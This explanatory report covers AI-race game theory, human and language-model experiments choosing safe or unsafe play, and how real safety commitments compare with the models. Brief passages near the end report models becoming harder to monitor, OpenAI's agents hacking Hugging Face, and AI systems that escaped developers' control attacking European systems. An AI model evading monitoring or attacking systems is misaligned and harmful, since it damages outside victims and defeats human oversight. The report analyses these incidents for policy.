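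The other prediction was that people's attitudes to risk would affect how they played. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Their choice of gamble did not predict how often they played UNSAFE.

Domingos and Han added the 10% level later, after seeing that people did not behave as the model predicted. At this level, people played UNSAFE 64% of the time. This rate differs significantly from the rate at each of the other levels in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for participants' backgrounds and for paired players' influence on each other. They also ran the three levels at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the participants at 10% and only 23% at 60%, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

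### How people responded to their rivals

After these predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The patterns they found are exploratory, and a new experiment would have to confirm them.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to play UNSAFE if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607, so the odds of playing UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of playing UNSAFE to about 65%. This estimate applies to players who had just played SAFE themselves and were roughly level with their rival.

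The effect is significant in all four main regressions that test it. It is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to be unsafe. There the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Domingos and Han matched players at random, so a pair's shared tendency may itself have come from the two players responding to each other earlier in the race.

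Results also differ on the effect of a player's own last move. The main regressions show no clear effect, but in the registered analysis, people who had just played UNSAFE were less likely to play it again. People who played UNSAFE in the first round played it more often later, but this is clearly significant only in a regression that leaves out what happened in between.

The effect of a player's position in the race, which the paper's title refers to, is less reliable than the effect of the rival's last move. The table combines the coefficients from the fullest regression to show how being one step further ahead changes the odds of playing UNSAFE.

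| In the previous round | Change in the odds of UNSAFE per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played SAFE | 26% lower |
| Only the rival played UNSAFE | 7% lower |
| Only the player played UNSAFE | 19% higher |
| Both played UNSAFE | 23% higher |

Players who have fallen behind play UNSAFE more often mainly after both players have been safe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out first-round choices. The effect of falling behind is hard to isolate, partly because playing UNSAFE puts people ahead, so the leaders include many who were inclined to be unsafe from the start.

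Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. A stronger test would pair people with a computer whose moves the researchers set at random. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The most complete regression leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

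### Opening unsafe and then copying

Domingos and Han built a model to explain the pattern. It includes AS, AU and the two copying strategies, CS, which opens with SAFE, and CAS, which opens with UNSAFE.

Against AS, a CAS player gains half a step by playing UNSAFE in the first round. It sees that its rival played SAFE, does the same from then on, and wins the prize with its half-step lead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that one UNSAFE round creates a setback risk of less than 7%. CAS averages about 103, compared with 49 for AU against AS and 59 for two safe players. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, CAS averages about 99. AS is therefore never stable once CAS is available.

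When two CAS players meet, both are unsafe throughout, just like two AU players. Unsafe play by both is the model's stable outcome at maximum risks of 10% and 60%. At 90%, the stable strategy is CS. Against an unsafe rival, a CS player falls half a step behind and stays there, so it loses the prize but can't suffer a setback. Its payoff averages about 17, compared with 7 for an unsafe player against the same rival.

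This last result depends on the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. If losers faced the risk too, CS would average about 3 against an unsafe rival, and an entirely unsafe population would also be stable at 90%. The rule fits dangers that arise only when a company deploys a winning product, not dangers that arise during development.

The model matches people's behaviour only roughly, and only when its players are quite erratic. In the best fit, a player has just a 0.62 probability of copying someone who earned 50 points more, and tries a random strategy 5% of the time. Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing the data and then fitted the model to three levels of risk, so the match is weak evidence that people use these strategies.

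The experiment also doesn't test how strategies spread. Each participant played only one race, so nobody could see which strategies had earned the most and copy them. All the race models assume that developers do this.

### What copying strategies would change in the earlier models

Most earlier models of sanctions and rewards compare developers that are always safe with those that are always unsafe. Adding CAS to the basic short race undermines some of their results.

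With the usual prize of 10,000 and race length of 100, a setback risk of 0.9 is deep in the compliance zone. Safety spreads there because an always unsafe developer averages only 15 per round from the prize against a safe rival, while two safe developers average 50 each. But CAS plays UNSAFE just once, so its setback risk is under 1% and it averages nearly 100 against a safe rival. Safe developers in the compliance zone are therefore still vulnerable to a developer that plays UNSAFE once and then plays safe.

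At this level of risk, CAS can't spread among conditionally safe (CS) developers. A CS developer and a CAS developer take turns being unsafe, finish together and average about 34 each, whereas two CS developers average 50. CS made no difference to the original short-race results, but it becomes important once developers can open with UNSAFE and then copy their opponent.

A pledge without a penalty also looks weaker. It held near the top of the dilemma zone because the model assumed that developers who broke it would act unsafely in every round. A developer that breaks its pledge only once could win the prize at almost no risk.

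Sanctions can still work if they respond to a single violation. A developer gains half a step from the violation, so an institution that slows the developer by more than half a step for one round removes the whole advantage. Punishment by a rival is less reliable, because the offender keeps its lead if punishing slows the rival as much as it slows the offender.

### Language models in the same race

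*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, repeats the race with language models. The researchers told each model the rules and the state of the race and asked it to choose SAFE or UNSAFE, with the same model playing both companies. They compared seven models with the people in the earlier experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people played UNSAFE 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The rates were much lower for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%).

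The researchers give separate rates for each level of risk for five of the models. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

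The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at 10% and almost always safe at 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60%. This pattern gives the two companies the highest combined earnings. But Opus was playing against a copy of itself, which makes it much easier for both sides to settle on safety than it would be for two different players.

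People varied far more than any one language model did, so a language model can match people's average without behaving like them. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races and found eleven patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's play fit none of them.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, with 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of their choices. The share was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, which responded more to its position in the race. These shares are weak evidence of how strongly each factor affects behaviour, because the statistical model predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

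### Races with three to five language models

In the basic theory, more competitors make unsafe development more likely. Pham and colleagues tested larger races only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%.

These results neither confirm nor refute the theory, because adding players also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races. The rise from 54% to 84% for GPT-5.4-nano may not be due to the extra competitor, since there was no matching two-player race.

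Instructions about a company's character mattered much more. In a separate test, telling the models that their company's executive was highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Without such an instruction, GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE more often in the larger races when it was last than when it was leading. When instructed to be risk-seeking, it played UNSAFE more often when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies that are often unsafe are more likely to be leading.

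### Did the language models understand the race?

Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger, newer models such as Claude Opus 5 may not make the same mistakes. The researchers did not give the seven main models this test, so it is not known how well they understood the race.

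Qwen's choices also depended on details that should not matter, since they left the game unchanged. The researchers replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q and varied the story around the game. Changing the story moved the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q did.

### Language models as regulators

Earlier work with older models had a similar problem. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the user, developer and regulator in the three-party game from *Trust AI Regulation?*. In the version where users adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules, the theory predicts that everyone cooperates when enforcement costs are low, but not when they are high.

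OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly cooperated in a single round of this game, whether the cost of enforcement was low or high. With Mistral Large, users refused to adopt AI, developers were unsafe and regulators did not enforce the rules at either cost. Each language model therefore matched the theory at one cost and contradicted it at the other.

Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so. Those played by Mistral Large became less cooperative at first and then recovered. Giving one of the players a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, mostly ended the cooperation GPT-4o had shown in a single round. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' training data may include negative views of regulators.

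### Has anyone tested an intervention in a race?

No published experiment appears to have tested rewards, sanctions or safety commitments inside an AI race, with either people or language models. Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and liability as topics for future work. Buscemi and colleagues include a fixed penalty for unsafe developers and vary what regulators earn for catching them. Balabanova and colleagues combine their model of media and regulation with a language-model analysis. Neither of these last two studies includes a race.

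The closest test of interventions uses one-off decisions. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 scenarios based on AI risks, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides in 39% of cases. Changes to the game improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. Unlike players in a race, the models couldn't see who was ahead or retaliate.

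In other games, language models have often broken promises that carried no penalty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that nine language models went back on a publicly announced action in about 57% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the language models hadn't chosen to make these promises. In the race model with voluntary commitments, the option to refuse a commitment protects useful risk-taking, and Shi and colleagues didn't test that option.

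An experiment on commitments could use the race that Domingos and Han designed. Before the first round, each pair would decide whether to sign a safety agreement with a penalty for breaking it. The theory predicts that people would sign at a maximum risk of 60%, where two safe players average 59 and two unsafe players average 27. The experiment would also show whether people play UNSAFE when the other player refuses to sign, as the theory requires.

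It would be a poor test of over-regulation, though. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players average only 2 points more than two safe ones, so people would hardly notice the loss if a sanction made them play safely. Researchers would need to make risk-taking more valuable, for example by letting fast players finish early and start another race.

### What can language models show about companies?

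A language model's choices in these games are weak evidence about how companies behave. A company has investors, employees and a reputation to protect, while the model loses nothing when it has a setback in a game. Running the same model 60 times is also more like asking one person the same question repeatedly than like observing 60 companies. The experiment with people did involve separate individuals playing for real money, but a £2 prize is far smaller than the stakes of AI development.

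Language models are more useful for preparing experiments. They can play thousands of races cheaply, helping researchers find unclear instructions or unexpected strategies before they pay people to take part. Their choices would also matter directly if companies or regulators let them make such decisions. The large differences between models and the effect of small changes in wording would then be risks, and researchers would have to test the particular model and instructions in use.

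## How have these results entered policy discussion, and how do real commitments compare?

No law or government policy appears to derive from these models. The documented links to policy discussion come from the researchers themselves, who cited official documents, wrote for the public and received money from an organisation active in AI policy. Governments and AI companies have made their own safety arrangements, most of which resemble the modelled pledge without a penalty. The few that carry penalties fine violators instead of slowing their development.

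### From the papers to the policy debate

Han and his co-authors wrote their first papers while the European Union was working out how to regulate AI. Their paper on voluntary commitments cites the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI as a notable example of governments catching up with the technology. They present their results as directly relevant to designing regulation.

In 2021, members of the group summarised their work for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. They called short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons". They recommended regulating the sprints first, warned that regulating marathons could stop them from reaching their potential, and argued that one rule for both would work badly. They cited the White Paper for the claim that regulators struggle to know in advance which races will end well.

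The papers advise regulating only sprints in the dilemma zone. The article omits this limit and reports that developers who always skipped precautions always won the sprints, so a reader would conclude that every sprint needs regulating.

The EU's AI Act, the law that followed the White Paper, distinguishes between kinds of AI by their use and risk, not by how long a race is expected to last. Regulators sorted medicines and machinery by risk long before anyone modelled an AI race, so the Act's use of different rules for different kinds of AI is poor evidence that these models influenced it.

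The funding is easier to document. Han and colleagues acknowledge the Future of Life Institute grant that started the project and a Leverhulme Research Fellowship for Han. The Future of Life Institute also scores AI companies on safety and publishes a newsletter about the AI Act, so it has a stake in the debate. That doesn't show that it shaped the results, and a warning about over-regulation would be awkward for anyone campaigning for strict rules. The funding also doesn't show that policymakers used the results.

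### How well did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House created no system for monitoring compliance and no penalties.

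The most thorough study of whether companies kept these commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

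The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best where the promise suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, since a company may have good security and say little about it. Their paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100% in the table.

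We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, many of them might have scored about as well without signing.

In the race model, a rival learns something useful when a developer accepts an agreement, because the rival can punish the developer for breaking it. Rivals learned much less from seeing a company sign the voluntary commitments in 2023, since the company that scored 13% had agreed to essentially the same text as the one that scored 83%.

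The first version of the text also covered only models more powerful than any already available, so a company behind the leaders could build new models that the text didn't cover. In a race, a slightly slower developer has the strongest reason to cut corners, since it loses if everyone is careful. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

### What did companies promise in Seoul?

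The promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later reached twenty. By late 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

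Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

These grades apply to documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. Stelling and colleagues also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks' vague wording is a more serious problem. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often leave unclear who would decide. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to consider something, and therefore hard to punish it.

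Several frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards. The modelled agreement also makes safety depend on rivals, since a committed developer skips precautions when its rival refuses to commit. In the model, however, the rival announces its refusal before the race, while the real frameworks let each company judge for itself, partway through, whether the others have become less careful.

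In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The race model helps explain why a lead would matter. A developer that pauses does not advance, while an unsafe rival advances 1.5 steps per round. A developer with a 30-step lead could therefore pause for 20 rounds before the rival caught up, but one with no lead would fall behind immediately and might lose the prize.

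The episode also shows how the model simplifies voluntary commitments by assuming that an agreement lasts for the entire race. A real company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

### Who checks, and can anyone punish a breach?

Companies mostly check their own compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company is following its framework, and recommends independent reviews. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission them.

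California's law SB-53 attaches a penalty to these promises. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

This is the closest real counterpart to a safety commitment with a penalty, because the company writes the promise and pays a fine for breaking it. But the company can't openly refuse to make a promise. If it wants to take risks, it can instead write a framework that demands very little. Such a framework protects it from fines much as an open refusal would, but may mislead a rival or customer who doesn't read it closely. In the model, refusal helps to control unsafe development only because the other developer sees it and responds.

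### The European code and the law behind it

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report by the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

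A company that declines to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Signing is one way to show compliance. The Act requires developers of models that could cause widespread harm to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. A company can avoid these duties only by keeping its models out of the European market.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce them. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the race models' terms, this combines a sanction on every unsafe developer with a voluntary guide to avoiding it.

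The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

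A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

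Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, whose supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups ask EU leaders to use the Commission's full range of powers, including fines and removing models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

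Punishment is therefore less certain than in the race models. In Europe, companies know the maximum fine but not how likely they are to have to pay it.

### The White House accord of 2026

The United States returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord fits on one page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment and to prevent them from hacking other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor check these controls.

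The law firm reports that the president called this approach "self-policing". The accord has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials and the companies set some deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

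These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In early 2027, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to find out whether the auditor is doing a good job.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that provides AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. But the earlier model of regulatory markets supports her concern, because a flat fee in that model gave private regulators no reason to be thorough. Under the accord, the company being checked also hires the auditor.

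### Which modelled arrangements do these resemble?

The table gives the closest match for each real arrangement.

| Arrangement | Can a company decline? | Who checks? | What can a breach cost? | Closest match in the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | No official body | Reputation | Pledge without a penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Mostly the company itself | Reputation | Pledge without a penalty |
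| California's SB-53 | No, if it is a large frontier developer | The state | Up to $1 million per violation | Commitment with a penalty, without the right to refuse |
| EU code and AI Act | The code, yes; the law, only by staying out of the market | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, or restricted market access | Sanction on every unsafe developer |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes, perhaps at a political price | The company, its board and an auditor it hires | Reputation and political goodwill | Pledge without a penalty |

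None of these commitments matches the safety agreement that works best in the model, which combines a free choice to refuse, a penalty for cheating and a response to refusal. In the 2023 commitments, for example, each company's promise stood whether or not its rivals signed, so a company that kept its promise while a rival refused could lose a short race. Anthropic's revised policy comes closer to the model's agreement in this respect because it takes competitors into account.

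The penalties also differ, since all the sanctions in the race models slow a developer down and a fine does not. To deter unsafe development in a short race, a fine has to be large compared with the prize.

In the usual example with a setback risk of 0.6, the fine had to exceed 20 per round. An unsafe developer needs roughly 67 rounds to finish, so the fines would total about 1,330, or 13% of the prize. By that measure, a single $1 million fine would be large enough only if the prize were below $7.5 million. The maximum European fine of 3% of turnover would be large enough only if the prize were less than a quarter of the company's annual turnover.

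These limits are less strict if developers compare total winnings from each race instead of winnings per round. A fine of 5% of the prize would then be enough, so a $1 million fine would suffice for prizes up to $20 million, and a fine of 3% of turnover for prizes up to 60% of turnover. Both calculations assume that regulators catch every offender. A company that expects AI to multiply its revenue could still choose to pay either fine rather than comply.

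Restricting access to the market may be a stronger penalty. During a short race, it would mainly take away sales, which are worth little compared with the prize. But if it continued after the race, it would also take away part of the prize. Han and colleagues make a similar point about vaccines, whose developers can't profit until they have shown the authorities that the product is safe. The winner of an AI race can usually deploy its product without showing this first.

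Suppose Europe could withhold its share of the prize from any unsafe winner, and nobody else collected that share. At a setback risk of 0.6, safety would become risk-dominant if Europe held more than 44% of the prize. If developers were already safe, a share of about 17% would be enough to ensure that none of them could gain by switching to unsafe development alone. A large market can therefore influence a race even if it can't slow anyone down, as long as the winner needs that market.

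### When refusing has a political price

A company that refused to sign an accord at the White House might lose political goodwill or government contracts. The model of voluntary commitments leaves out this pressure to sign. When the pressure is added to the model, it can do harm in two ways.

Suppose refusing to commit reduces a developer's payoff by 10 per round, a fifth of what a safe developer averages from the prize. If a strong penalty deters cheating, committed developers then replace honest risk-takers when the risk of a setback is above about 0.07, instead of 0.33. Most of the protection for useful risk-taking disappears, because developers now commit to avoid this loss even when they would all earn more by refusing.

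Without a penalty for cheating, pressure to sign mainly encourages false promises. A risk-taker can escape that pressure by signing and then skipping precautions, and its rivals no longer get a warning that it is taking risks.

Pressure to make promises also makes it harder for an unsafe industry to recover. Without that pressure, the population can drift from false promises to open refusal, and developers that keep their promises can then replace the refusers. If refusing greatly lowers a developer's payoff, the industry stays stuck with false promises.

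### Do these cases call for binding rules?

Supporters of binding rules can point to the record of voluntary promises. Companies kept about half of their promises to the White House, as far as the public can tell, and eight of the Seoul signatories had not published the framework they promised. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether companies manage severe risks adequately.

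Opponents of early rules can point out that regulators have limited knowledge. Han and colleagues cite concerns that strict rules could make new technologies too risky to invest in, and that start-ups would find compliance harder than large companies would. Wang and colleagues also see some advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different approaches and work across countries with different laws.

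In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up the responsible authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to follow the rules before anyone had settled how to show compliance.

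These cases can't settle whether the models are right. Nobody has measured the setback risk in any of these races, so we can't tell which zone they fall in. Poor compliance with a pledge doesn't prove that a law would have worked better, and the Commission's powers are too new for a fair comparison. The European delay shows that rules can be adopted before the means to apply them exist, but not that the rules suppressed anything useful.

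The case against restraint looks weaker for the most powerful AI models than it does in the papers, because these models' failures have already affected outsiders. Uuk refers to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the open letter, AI systems whose developers had lost control of them also attacked European computer systems. Han and colleagues don't count harm to such victims when they warn about over-regulation, so their warning applies better to products whose failures mostly hurt the company that made them.

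Han and colleagues suggested that a body such as the EU or the United Nations could enforce safety agreements. The EU can now punish companies that sell in its market, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international. In November 2026 the EU was seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.
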